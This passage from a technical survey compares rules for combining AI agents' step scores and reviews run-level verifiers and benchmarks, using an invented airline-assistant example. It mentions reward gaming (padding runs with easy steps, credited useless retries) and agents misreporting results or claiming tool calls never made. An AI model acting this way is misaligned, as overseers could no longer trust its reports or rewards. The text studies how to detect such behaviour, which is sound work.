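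In a new run, Run C, the assistant opens the customer's profile, mistypes the booking number and gets an error, looks up the right booking, reads the fare rules, and then refuses the cancellation and offers a change. The five steps score 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Run C succeeds because the typing error did no harm. Run B also succeeds, and only Run A fails.

| Rule | Formula | Run A (fails) | Run B | Run C |
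|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_t s_t$ | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Mean | $\frac1n\sum_t s_t$ | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Product | $\prod_t s_t$ | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | $\min_t s_t$ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Maximum | $\max_t s_t$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Last score | $s_n$ | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Weighted mean, with $w_t=t$ | $\sum_t w_t s_t\big/\sum_t w_t$ | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

*Here $s_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $n$ is the number of steps.*

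The sum, the maximum and the last score all wrongly select Run A over Run B. Run A wins on the sum only because of the refund announcement, a step that depends on the run's own mistake. Without that step, its total would be only 2.6. The last score depends only on the announcement.

Run B has the higher mean, but only by a small margin that would disappear in a longer run. A run with nineteen steps at 0.9 and one forbidden cancellation at 0.1 has a mean of 0.86, well above Run B's 0.75. SeekJudge, the judge for computer-use agents, averages its step scores, so a single disastrous step affects the result less in a longer run.

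The product and the minimum always penalize the cancellation, but they also heavily penalize Run C's typing error, even though it was repaired. Such repaired errors are common. In AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues report that 12.4% of the steps in successful GAIA runs are labeled "wrong". At four steps per run, that is about one wrong step for every two successful runs.

Preferring Run B to Run C does no harm, since both succeed. But the minimum and the product can also rank a failed run above a successful one if the failed run has no conspicuous error. Suppose the assistant looks up the booking (0.9) and then tells the customer that it can't help (0.4). This run's minimum is 0.4 and its product is 0.36, so it beats Run C on both. Its product is also higher than Run B's, because it has fewer numbers to multiply. The geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores,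 removes this advantage. The order is then Run B (0.75), Run C (0.67), the run that gave up (0.60) and Run A (0.54).

The weighted mean in the table gives later steps more weight, on the assumption that the agent has had time to repair its early mistakes. That assumption fails if the assistant cancels the booking in its first step and then writes four polite messages. A developer can instead set the weights by type of action, as Wang and colleagues did for their memory agent, or by criterion, as weighted rubrics do for a whole run.

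### What the scores mean

None of these rules is best for every reward model, because the right choice depends on whether the scores measure correctness, value or advantage.

*Correctness* scores suit the product. The probability that every step is correct is

$$\Pr(\text{all correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Pr(\text{step } t\text{ correct}\mid \text{earlier steps correct}).$$

If the scores are these conditional probabilities, the product is exact. It is also exact if the reward model rates each step separately and the steps are independent. But mistakes tend to come together, and then a product of separate ratings is too low. Whatever the dependence between the steps, the true probability lies within these limits:

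$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_t(1-s_t)\Big)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{all correct})\;\le\;\min_t s_t.$$

For Run B, the limits are 0 and 0.7, and the product is 0.31. The upper limit is the lowest step score, so the minimum is the most optimistic estimate the scores allow. This estimate is exact if all the other steps are correct whenever the lowest-scoring one is. Lightman and colleagues found that the product and the minimum worked about equally well for choosing mathematical solutions.

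An agent can succeed without getting every step right, unlike a proof. A partial remedy is to score correctable mistakes less harshly, as Qiu and colleagues did in DataPRM by giving them 0.5. If Run C's typing error scored 0.5, the product of that run's step scores would rise to 0.33, just above Run B's, but its minimum would still be lower.

*Value* scores suit the last-score rule. Under the probabilities assumed at the start for the airline assistant, the Q scores of Run B's four actions are 0.65, 0.68, 0.66 and 1.00. The last score is correct because the refusal completes the task. The product of the four is only 0.29 because it counts the earlier uncertainty about the outcome three times, even though the refusal has resolved it. In Run A, the Q score falls to zero at the cancellation and stays there, so the last score is again correct.

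An accurate value estimate already accounts for the whole history, so older estimates add nothing to it. However, using only the latest estimate makes the judgement depend on a single prediction. Run A's invented scores also show the problem with applying the rule to the wrong kind of score. The refund announcement's 0.8 is defensible as a correctness rating of that one message, but as a value it would mean that the run was likely to succeed after the forbidden cancellation.

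*Advantage* scores suit the sum. If $R$ is the final reward, and the value at the end of the run equals $R$, then

$$\sum_t A(h_t,a_t)=R-V(h_0)-\sum_t\big[V(h_{t+1})-Q(h_t,a_t)\big].$$

Each bracket is the change in value caused by the tool's response, after the agent has chosen an action. If every action has one fixed result, the brackets are zero and the sum telescopes to the change in value from start to finish. The sum then ranks attempts at the same task by how they ended.

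The airline's tools are less predictable. Run A's advantages add up to −0.60 and Run B's to +0.40, but the actual changes in value are −0.64 and +0.36. Both changes are 0.04 lower than the sums because of bad luck with the tools. The first query's timeout lowered the value by 0.08, and the second query's success raised it by 0.04.

Summed advantages measure the agent's choices and exclude luck in its tools' results, which makes them suitable for training. A developer deciding which finished run to use needs to include that luck, because a customer gets no benefit from a run in which the agent chose well but every tool failed.

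### What the mathematics experiments found

An experiment in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) allows a test of this reasoning. It used reward models trained on easier competition problems to choose among solutions to both easier and harder ones. Some models learned from human step labels. Others learned from labels computed by continuing each solution and checking the answers, so their scores estimate value.

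The last-score rule did not work very well for models trained on human labels. It worked much better for the models trained on continuations, as one would expect if their scores measure value. It also worked better for models trained on a mixture of step labels and final-answer labels. Those models learn to predict, at the last step of a solution, whether the whole solution is right, so their last score is close to an outcome score.

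The match is only partial, though, because Sun and colleagues present the comparison as curves without exact figures, and they found that the minimum generally worked well in best-of-N selection. The minimum may work well there because a mathematical solution seldom recovers from a real error. Once its value estimate falls, it stays low, so the minimum and the last score pick similar solutions. The two rules should differ more for agents, which often learn from an error message and correct themselves.

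The product did best in weighted voting. This method adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer:

$$S(y)=\sum_{i:\,\text{answer}_i=y}\;\prod_t s_{i,t}.$$

In one problem, a robot that travels a kilometre in 2.5 hours crosses a hallway in 90 seconds, and the task is to find the hallway's length. The wrong answer, 36 metres, had 139 votes, and the right answer, 10 metres, had 99. But the solutions for 36 metres had a total score of 11.3, compared with 23.7 for the right answer. One of the wrong solutions mixed up its units, and the steps after that scored so low that the product of their scores was less than 0.0001.

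Developers can use the same voting method for agents that answer questions. For the airline assistant, they would have to group runs by what happened to the booking, because two correct messages to a customer are rarely worded the same way.

Sun and colleagues also tried averaging the odds, $s_t/(1-s_t)$. High scores dominate this average, because a score of 0.9 has odds of 9 while a score of 0.1 has odds of 0.11. Run A would get 4.9 and Run B 3.2, and the forbidden cancellation would have little effect on the result.

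The rules can rank differently when the combined score is used to train a model. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They combined each solution's step scores into one reward using the mean, product, maximum or minimum. On grade-school problems, the maximum worked best, raising accuracy by a third relative to the starting model. The mean and the minimum made the model worse. On harder competition problems, every process-based reward lowered accuracy, and an ordinary outcome reward worked best.

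This evidence is too weak to justify preferring the maximum. Pan and colleagues used different batch sizes and learning rates for different rules, so the differences in results may not come from the rules alone. The model was also very weak. In a side experiment with the product rule, versions trained on only one of the two problem sets solved between 0.5% and 2.6% of the test problems. At that level, a few more correct answers can produce a large relative gain. The maximum also has a weakness as a training reward, because one excellent step makes up for any number of bad ones.

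### Progress advantage: from tokens to steps to runs

Oh and colleagues use an agent and its earlier version to calculate a score for each token. A developer then has to combine the token scores into a score for each step, and the step scores into a score for the run. Oh and colleagues tried 25 pairs of rules for doing this on customer-service, shopping, tool-calling and office tasks.

On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, taking the mean over tokens and then the minimum over steps worked well for choosing the best of eight runs. For predicting whether a single run would succeed, the best combination was the maximum over tokens and then the mean over steps. Oh and colleagues suggest that the minimum over steps rules out runs with even one poor step, and that the maximum over tokens picks out the few tokens that show whether a step worked.

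These explanations came after the results, and other tasks favoured other pairs. The best pair for predicting success on the retail tasks was the minimum over tokens followed by the last step. Oh and colleagues' explanation is that retail requests such as returns and exchanges often end with one decisive tool call, so the last step carries most of the information, whereas airline requests involve negotiation over policy, which spreads the evidence across the conversation. In tool calling with Qwen3.5-9B, the mean over tokens followed by the last step was clearly best.

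A developer with a new task wouldn't know the best pair in advance, so Oh and colleagues also tested one fixed pair for each purpose. In best-of-eight selection, progress advantage still ranked first of eight methods, but its average rank worsened from 1.50 to 2.44. In predicting success, its average rank worsened from 1.62 to 3.75, and it came second to Claude Sonnet 4.6 used as a judge. This test is still somewhat favourable, because they picked the fixed pairs from the same results. For selection, the paper's text gives the fixed pair as mean then maximum, but a table caption gives it as last then last.

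These results don't match the theoretical argument for summing advantages. One reason is that the training penalty pushes an agent's typical score above zero, so a sum tends to grow with the length of the run. Averaging avoids this. Averaging over both tokens and steps produced the perfect selection in Sokoban with the true reference model.

The formula for the token minimum also does not match its name. It subtracts the lowest log-probability under the reference model from the lowest under the trained agent, and the two may belong to different tokens. Suppose the agent gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and the reference model gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The second token has the lower advantage, log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, but the formula gives log(0.2/0.1) = +0.69, a good score instead of a bad one.

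The position of the lowest step score can also help locate the mistake that made a run fail. In failed runs by teams of agents, Oh and colleagues picked the step with the lowest progress advantage as the decisive mistake. On the runs from a hand-built agent system, this method was nearly as accurate as a model trained specifically to find such mistakes.

### Choosing the best of eight runs with step labels

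Fan and colleagues compared simpler rules on GAIA, with eight runs per task. A judge labelled each step +1, 0 or −1 and predicted whether the run had succeeded. They then selected a run in one of four ways:

- *Number of correct steps* takes the run with the most +1 labels.
- *Share of correct steps* takes the run with the highest proportion of +1 labels.
- *Outcome only* takes the first run that the judge considers successful.
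- *Outcome, then steps* keeps the runs that the judge considers successful and uses the step labels to choose among them.

| Judge | Number of correct steps | Share of correct steps | Outcome only | Outcome, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 50.9 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 49.1 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 35.9 | 50.9 |
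| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.7 | 45.3 | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 41.5 | 47.2 | 37.7 | 43.4 |

*Percentage of tasks for which the selected run was correct. Majority voting reached 49.1% and perfect selection would reach 77.4%.*

The paper doesn't state the number of tasks, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/53, which suggests there were 53. One task is then worth 1.9 percentage points, and many of the gaps in the table amount to only one or two tasks. The models appear as "generators" in the original table, but the same models are listed as "step evaluators" in a later one. All five rows have the same figures for majority voting and perfect selection, so the models probably judged the same runs.

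Scoring runs by the share of correct steps beat scoring them by the number of correct steps for all five judges, by two to four tasks. The share corresponds to a mean and the number to a sum, so this result fits the problem with sums in Run A. Failed GAIA runs in the benchmark are nearly twice as long as successful ones, so they have more steps that could be labelled +1.

Adding step labels to the outcome prediction helped every judge, but by only one task for Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. For the weakest judge, the combination did worse than the share of correct steps alone, because the outcome predictions removed some good runs before the step labels were used. Only three of the five judges beat majority voting with the combination, one of them by one task. The best evidence for combining the two comes from DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which gained four tasks over its outcome predictions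 alone and five over its step labels alone.

Fan and colleagues then removed the rule that a later step scores −1 if it depends on an earlier mistake that scored −1. The results are for the combined method.

| Judge | With inherited mistakes | Each step judged separately | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1 | 52.8 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 64.2 | 50.9 | −7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 58.5 | 52.8 | −3 |

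When the judges rated each step separately, each made 27 or 28 correct selections. Their results differed again with inheritance, and Fan and colleagues conclude that inheritance helps only judges that can reliably trace the consequences of a mistake.

Inheritance could have this effect because it lowers the average more when later steps depend on an uncorrected mistake. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of a ten-step run. If it never corrects the mistake and every later step depends on it, inheritance lowers the share of correct steps from 90% to 30%, but the share stays at 90% if the agent corrects the mistake at once. The average then penalizes Run A's forbidden cancellation heavily and Run C's typing error lightly, which neither the minimum nor an ordinary mean can do. Inheritance also magnifies the judge's own errors, because one false −1 near the start can give a whole run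 a low score. However, the weaker judge's gain of two tasks out of 53 could easily be chance.

### Sums and minimums in training

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each step as well as one for the run. Normally, a step's *return* is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, and training favours actions with high returns. Fan and colleagues cite an alternative from *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to reason. In min-form credit assignment, the return is the lowest future reward instead:

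$$G_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{k=t}^{n}s_k,\qquad G_t^{\text{min}}=\min_{k\ge t}s_k.$$

The sum and the minimum favour different actions at the fourth step of Runs A and B, where the airline assistant chooses between cancelling and refusing. Cancelling scores 0.1, but the refund announcement that follows adds 0.8, so the summed return is 0.9. Refusing ends the run with a return of 0.7. Training on the sum would teach the assistant to cancel. Under the minimum, cancelling returns 0.1 and refusing returns 0.7, so training would teach it to refuse.

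Discounting later rewards would correct the sum only if it reduced the next step's score by more than a quarter. An agent could also raise its summed return, but not its minimum score, by adding easy, unnecessary steps that each add 0.9.

Min-form returns also stop counting an error once it is past, unlike a minimum over the whole run. In Run C, the first two steps get a return of 0.2 because the typing error is still ahead or under way. From the third step on, the return is 0.9. Pan and colleagues got poor results with the minimum, but they gave the lowest score in the solution as a single reward at its end, so they did not test min-form returns.

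Using the minimum step score as the score for the whole run ignores most of the other scores, so the agent gets no reward for improving a mediocre step if the run contains a worse one. The minimum is also sensitive to scoring errors. If a reward model wrongly gives a sound step a very low score 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, a run of 20 sound steps has a 64% chance of containing at least one such error.

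Another solution is to keep the sum but change the scores. Run A's sum is too high because every score is positive, so even a bad step adds to it. With Fan and colleagues' labels, Run A's steps are +1, 0, +1, −1 and −1, which add up to zero, while Run B's add up to 3. A neutral step now adds nothing. The same is true with true advantages, where the refund announcement scores exactly zero.

### Process rewards that depend on the answer

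A developer can also make the process score count only when the final answer is right, so that an agent can't earn a reward for a tidy run that fails. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, used such a gate to train an agent with a search engine and a code interpreter. Their quality score $q$ comes from a reward model that reads the whole run, but a combined step score could take its place. If $F$ is the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, measured by F1, the reward is

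$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format}\\ 0 & \text{if the format is right and } F=0\\ F+\alpha\max(0,q) & \text{if the format is right and } F>0,\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the quality score. An upper limit on $R$ keeps very high quality scores from dominating.

The formula activates the quality score when the agent's answer has some overlap with the right answer, although Gong and colleagues describe the score as active only for correct predictions. If the right answer is "10 May 1904" and the agent answers "12 May 1904", two of the three words match, so the F1 score is 0.67 and the agent gets the quality reward for a wrong date.

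Once a run passes the gate, its score depends on the qualities the reward model was trained to prefer. Gong and colleagues trained it on pairs of runs, each pairing a poor run with a version that a language model had repaired. Among runs with correct answers, they preferred those that were short, avoided repetition and contained no words of doubt such as "maybe", "probably" or "recheck". An airline assistant that wrote "I should recheck the fare rules" would lose points for a sensible precaution. These preferences may also help explain why the trained agent's runs averaged only 251 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for a rival trained on the same reinforcement-learning data.

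When Gong and colleagues removed the quality reward, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 35.0% to 29.0%. Most of this drop came from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, where the agent went from seven correct answers to one. On the other three benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

For the airline assistant, a gated process score could rank Run B above a run that also passes the outcome check but only through a lucky guess. Run A would get no credit for its three sensible steps because it ends with the booking gone.

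That last effect is also a drawback of the gate. If all eight attempts at a task fail with validly formatted answers that share no words with the correct one, they all get zero, and the agent can't learn which attempt came closest. A gated reward also gives no credit for useful steps in failed runs, like those Lu and colleagues found in failed searches. This happens most often on tasks the agent can't yet solve.

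## Judging a finished run as a whole

A reward model can approve almost every step of a run that fails. In an example from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a user asked for a list of neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn. The agent reached the right page and extracted the names, but its final answer left them out. A model that reads the finished run can detect the omission by comparing the answer with the request. It can return a verdict of success or failure, a preference between two runs, or a score against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

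### A weighted rubric

Coding agents often get a reward of 1 if their change passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reward treats all passing runs as equal, even if one agent went straight to the fault and another kept rereading the same files. It also treats all failing runs as equal, including those that came close to passing.

Han and colleagues therefore have a language model write a rubric for each task. The rubric covers which files and functions should matter, what kind of change to expect, whether the agent works in a sensible order and how many steps it should need. A reward model then reads the completed run $\tau$ and scores it:

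$$s(\tau)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,q_k(\tau).$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $q_k$ is how well the run meets that criterion, from 0 to 1. The paper calls this a process reward model, but in training it gives each run a single score.

The table applies an invented rubric to the airline assistant, with the weights in brackets.

| Run | Final check | Read the fare rules (0.5) | Decision fits the rules (0.3) | No needless calls (0.2) | Score |
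|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run B | Passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Refuses without reading the rules | Passes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Run A | Fails | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Cancels without reading the rules | Fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The rubric separates Run B from the lucky guess, which the final check can't do. But it also ranks Run A, with its forbidden cancellation, above the lucky guess. Han and colleagues prevent such reversals by combining the rubric score with the test result:

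$$R(\tau)=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,s(\tau) & \text{if the tests fail}\\ \gamma+(1-\gamma)\,s(\tau) & \text{if they pass,}\end{cases}\qquad \tfrac12<\gamma<1.$$

With $\gamma=0.6$, Run A gets 0.28 and the lucky guess gets 0.80. Every passing run now scores higher than every failing one, and the rubric score determines the order within each group. The ranking is only as reliable as the tests. If they are incomplete, a wrong fix that passes will always score higher than a nearly correct one that fails.

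A rubric that names the expected files can also penalize a good solution that changes other files. The language model MiniMax 2.5 both wrote the training rubrics and chose between runs that the tests couldn't separate, so the reward model may have learned MiniMax 2.5's preferences along with more general standards of good work.

### Writing criteria that fit the task

Microsoft researchers built the Universal Verifier to judge web agents. It writes its rubric from the request alone, before it sees the run. An early version wrote and scored the rubric in a single step and tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

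The early rubrics also contained requirements that users had not asked for. One user wanted a live music event in Nashville and some songs by its performers. The rubric required ticket information and web links as well, so the run earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those additions, the same run earned 5 of 6 points and passed.

Overlapping criteria cause a different problem, because they penalize the same mistake several times. In another task, an agent had to find who had the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The Universal Verifier deducted points for the wrong name but not for the net worth, because the agent had correctly looked up Timberlake's. Fan and colleagues' AgentProcessBench does the opposite, counting a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. The Universal Verifier can be more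 lenient because it judges the final answer separately.

Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. The airline assistant should offer a change of flight only if the fare rules forbid cancellation, and the verifier can't know whether they do until it has seen the run. It therefore calculates the process score from the set $\mathcal A$ of criteria that turned out to apply:

$$r_{\text{process}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\text{points available}_i}.$$

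The researchers estimate that better rubrics produced about half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with people. But writing the rubrics also adds randomness. With identical prompts, Cohen's kappa for agreement with human outcome labels varied between 0.64 and 0.71.

### Covering every screenshot

A web run can contain dozens of screenshots, so a judge can miss evidence just as it can in a long text record. The Universal Verifier rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, then examines the most relevant ones for each criterion more closely.

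One typical run had 47 screenshots and three criteria. The verifier made 65 model calls: 47 to rate the screenshots, ten to examine the selected ones, and eight for everything else. Many of these calls can run in parallel. The method depends on the initial ratings, because the verifier may never examine a decisive screenshot that it rated low.

The verifier scores the run against the rubric twice, first from the agent's text alone and then with the screenshots, which take precedence if the two conflict. This exposed an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement in an image-captioning score when the page it had opened gave 2.8%. The verifier also checks for unwanted side effects in a separate pass, since no rubric can list them all in advance. In one case, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart.

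### When process and outcome disagree

The process score measures how well the agent worked, given what it could control. Choosing the wrong product, inventing facts or giving up after one failed attempt lowers the score, but login walls, sold-out products and closed businesses don't, because the agent can't control them. The outcome verdict is whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

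If the airline's fare-rules system is down and the assistant honestly reports this after sensible retries, the run is a success on process but a failure on outcome. ParaAgent's answer reward would give that report its lowest score. Scoring process and outcome separately lets a developer credit the assistant's work without claiming that the customer got what they wanted.

The opposite disagreement occurs when an agent succeeds in a way it shouldn't have. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a restaurant table through one website, and the agent books it through another without trying the first. Under the Universal Verifier's outcome guidelines, the booking can count as a success, on the assumption that the user mainly wants the table. But the verifier's list of errors includes silently switching websites, so the process score can still fall. If the agent tries the first website, finds it blocked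 and gets the right result elsewhere, the run succeeds on both scores.

The Universal Verifier might reject the airline assistant's lucky refusal because it treats a claim without supporting evidence as a fabrication, even if the claim is true.

Across three benchmarks and two agents, the Universal Verifier passed 8 to 24 percentage points more runs on process than on outcome. The largest gap was for GPT-5 on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, where 63.5% of runs passed on process and 39.9% on outcome. Blocked runs explain only part of the difference. A run can also pass on process with 80% of the points, even if the missing points were for something essential.

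### How well verdicts match human judgement

AgentRewardBench, which Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues released in 2025, was an early test of judges for web agents. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents. No language-model judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful were failures according to the experts.

The true precision may have been even lower. The Microsoft researchers rechecked 30 runs that the experts had called successful and considered eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to open an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, and other people might apply the guidelines less strictly.

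How a run ended also strongly predicted its label. The experts marked 94% of the runs that exceeded their step budget as failures. A judge that called all of those runs failures and all the others successes would have agreed with the experts on 75% of runs without reading any of them.

To test the Universal Verifier, the researchers built CUAVerifierBench, which has human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators from the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The table compares the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two earlier judges. WebVoyager's judge reads the screenshots and the final answer, while WebJudge reads selected screenshots and the list of actions.

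| Judge and model | In-house runs: kappa | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Browserbase runs: kappa | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
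| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier passed very few failed runs, but it rejected almost a third of the successful ones. The researchers conclude that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. For outcomes, that conclusion depends on when the Browserbase annotators labeled the runs.

The kappa of 0.58 uses labels that the annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Before they saw either, their agreement with the verifier was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. Some of this disagreement came from annotator mistakes. Nearly all their changes to outcome labels were from success to failure, often because the verifier had identified a real fault. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche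 that met several conditions, but it missed a cheaper one in the results. The verdict may also have swayed the annotators. The in-house runs can't settle the question, because the researchers used them to refine the verifier.

For process scores, the claim holds even without the verifier's influence. The verifier's agreement with the annotators was 0.43, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.36 or 0.45, depending on the measure. People find it harder to agree on whether an agent worked well than on whether it succeeded.

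The researchers also attribute the verifier's advantage to its design, since giving the older judges GPT-5.2 helped only modestly. A comparison on the in-house runs supports this. With both using GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 and WebVoyager's judge reached 0.31. But with GPT-4o the Universal Verifier also passed 36% of the failed runs, so its very low rate of false passes depends on a strong model as well as the design.

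The choice of judge can greatly change a benchmark result. WebVoyager's own judge gave Fara-7B, a small web agent, a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. The older judge passes many failed runs and the newer one rejects many successful ones, so the true rate is probably in between.

### Choosing the better of two runs

Some evaluators compare two finished runs instead of judging one. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how well evaluators make this comparison. In each of its 1,171 pairs, both runs have the same request and tools, and the evaluator has to identify the better run.

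| Task family | Pairs | Example of a fault in the worse run | Agreement between two people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | Follows the old plan after the user changes the request | 0.71 |
| Error recovery | 361 | Repeats a failed call without changing it | 0.75 |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 275 | Claims to have used a tool it never called | 0.81 |
| Safety refusal | 51 | Helps with part of a harmful request before refusing | 0.86 |

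About 70% of the runs are unaltered attempts by agents. To make the comparisons harder, the researchers also created near misses by having a language model add one fault to the agent's text in a high-scoring run, such as relying on an outdated constraint. The tool calls and results stayed the same, so the worse run looked as polished as the original.

Language models chose the better run in each pair, and two people then compared 291 of the pairs independently. The kappas in the table measure how well these two agreed with each other. Wang, Hu and colleagues don't report how often the two people agreed with the benchmark's labels.

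The researchers tested three types of evaluator. Scalar reward models score each run separately. Generative reward models are trained to compare two runs and explain their choice, and general judges do the same without special training.

| Evaluator | Type | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Irrelevant tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
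| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Scalar | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 62.1 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 66.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | Judge | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Judge | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | Judge | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |

*Percentage of pairs in which the evaluator chose the better run. Guessing would give 50%. The average also includes three other planning sets.*

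The best judge and the best scalar model are less than one point apart on average, and Qwen-Plus may have had a small advantage because it produced some of the benchmark's runs. Differences between task families are much larger. GPT-5 was the best at recognizing good refusals, but it did no better than guessing on hard multi-turn planning, although that set has only 73 pairs, so its scores are imprecise. Scalar models were close to guessing on refusals, but one of them had the best result on error recovery, where error messages give clear signals.

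Many evaluators also rewarded activity that made no progress. They often scored unnecessary tool calls above a direct answer, and they gave credit for retries that were bound to fail. The airline assistant could therefore earn credit by repeating the same failed query.

Accuracy fell on long runs, but which evaluators lost the most accuracy depends on how length is measured. When the researchers grouped pairs by tokens, the judges' accuracy fell most sharply, and several judges did worse than guessing above 32,000 tokens. A judge reads both runs together, which doubles the amount of text. Even so, the drop above 32,000 tokens probably comes from very few pairs, since no single run in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens and most are far shorter. On pairs with more than 30 turns, however, the judges still chose correctly 65.8% of the time, while the scalar models' accuracy fell to 52.0%.

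### Looking beyond the record

All of these evaluators rely on what the run recorded. A screenshot can show the right text in a document that the agent never saved, so a verifier has to open the file to check that the text is there.

One way to judge a finished run is to have a program check the final state. Benchmarks such as OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, include hand-written checks for every task. For new tasks, a language model can write the program, but without information about where the application stores its data, it may write one that checks the wrong place.

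Two separate systems from 2026, both called VeriCUA, explore the environment instead. *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that first looks at the applications and files available after the run, uses what it finds to write a rubric, and then decides which screens, files or databases to check. Each result determines what it checks next.

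The verifier follows strict rules to turn its findings into a verdict. It can use the agent's own claim of success to decide where to look, but it needs direct evidence from a lasting source, such as a saved file, to conclude that a requirement is met. To mark a requirement as unmet, it needs two separate checks that agree. If the evidence is inconclusive, it gives no verdict.

Sun and colleagues compared this system with a judge that sees only the final screenshot and with programs that a language model wrote for each task. All three used Gemini 3 Flash.

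| Environment | Screenshot judge | Generated program | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 78.4 / 15.4 | 82.4 / 16.9 | 90.5 / 7.7 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 73.4 / 27.9 | 75.9 / 25.9 | 79.5 / 13.9 |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6 / 24.8 | 76.9 / 21.7 | 86.4 / 5.4 |

*Accuracy / share of failed runs that the verifier passed, both in percent.*

In one phone task, the agent had to record one video but recorded three. Both other methods passed the run, while VeriCUA found the extra videos in the phone's media store. The agents succeeded on only 23.7% of ScienceBoard tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would be 76.3% accurate, about as accurate as the generated programs.

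VeriCUA gave no verdict on 18% to 30% of the runs, and the table counts those as rejections. When it gave a verdict, it was right 89% to 95% of the time. On AndroidWorld, it reached a verdict on 82% of runs when it had access to files and databases, compared with 45% when it could only look at the screen, and it did not pass more failed runs with that access than without it.

One early set of phone tasks took about 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for a generated program.

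The benefit was much smaller when Sun and colleagues applied the method to recorded runs, where the verifier can search the record but can't collect new evidence. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 runs with human labels, VeriCUA's accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the 284 hardest runs, the gap was wider, at 70.4% against 57.0%. But a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 69.7% on those runs and 89.7% overall. VeriCUA used at least 345,000 tokens per run, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. For recorded runs, a stronger judge may therefore be a better use of resources than a longer search.

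### Learning what to check

Inspection can waste a lot of time if it is poorly targeted. *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. A judge decides what to check and when to stop, and a probe operates the computer. Only the judge is trained. Its reward for a correct verdict and its penalty for a wrong one are both larger when it doesn't use the probe.

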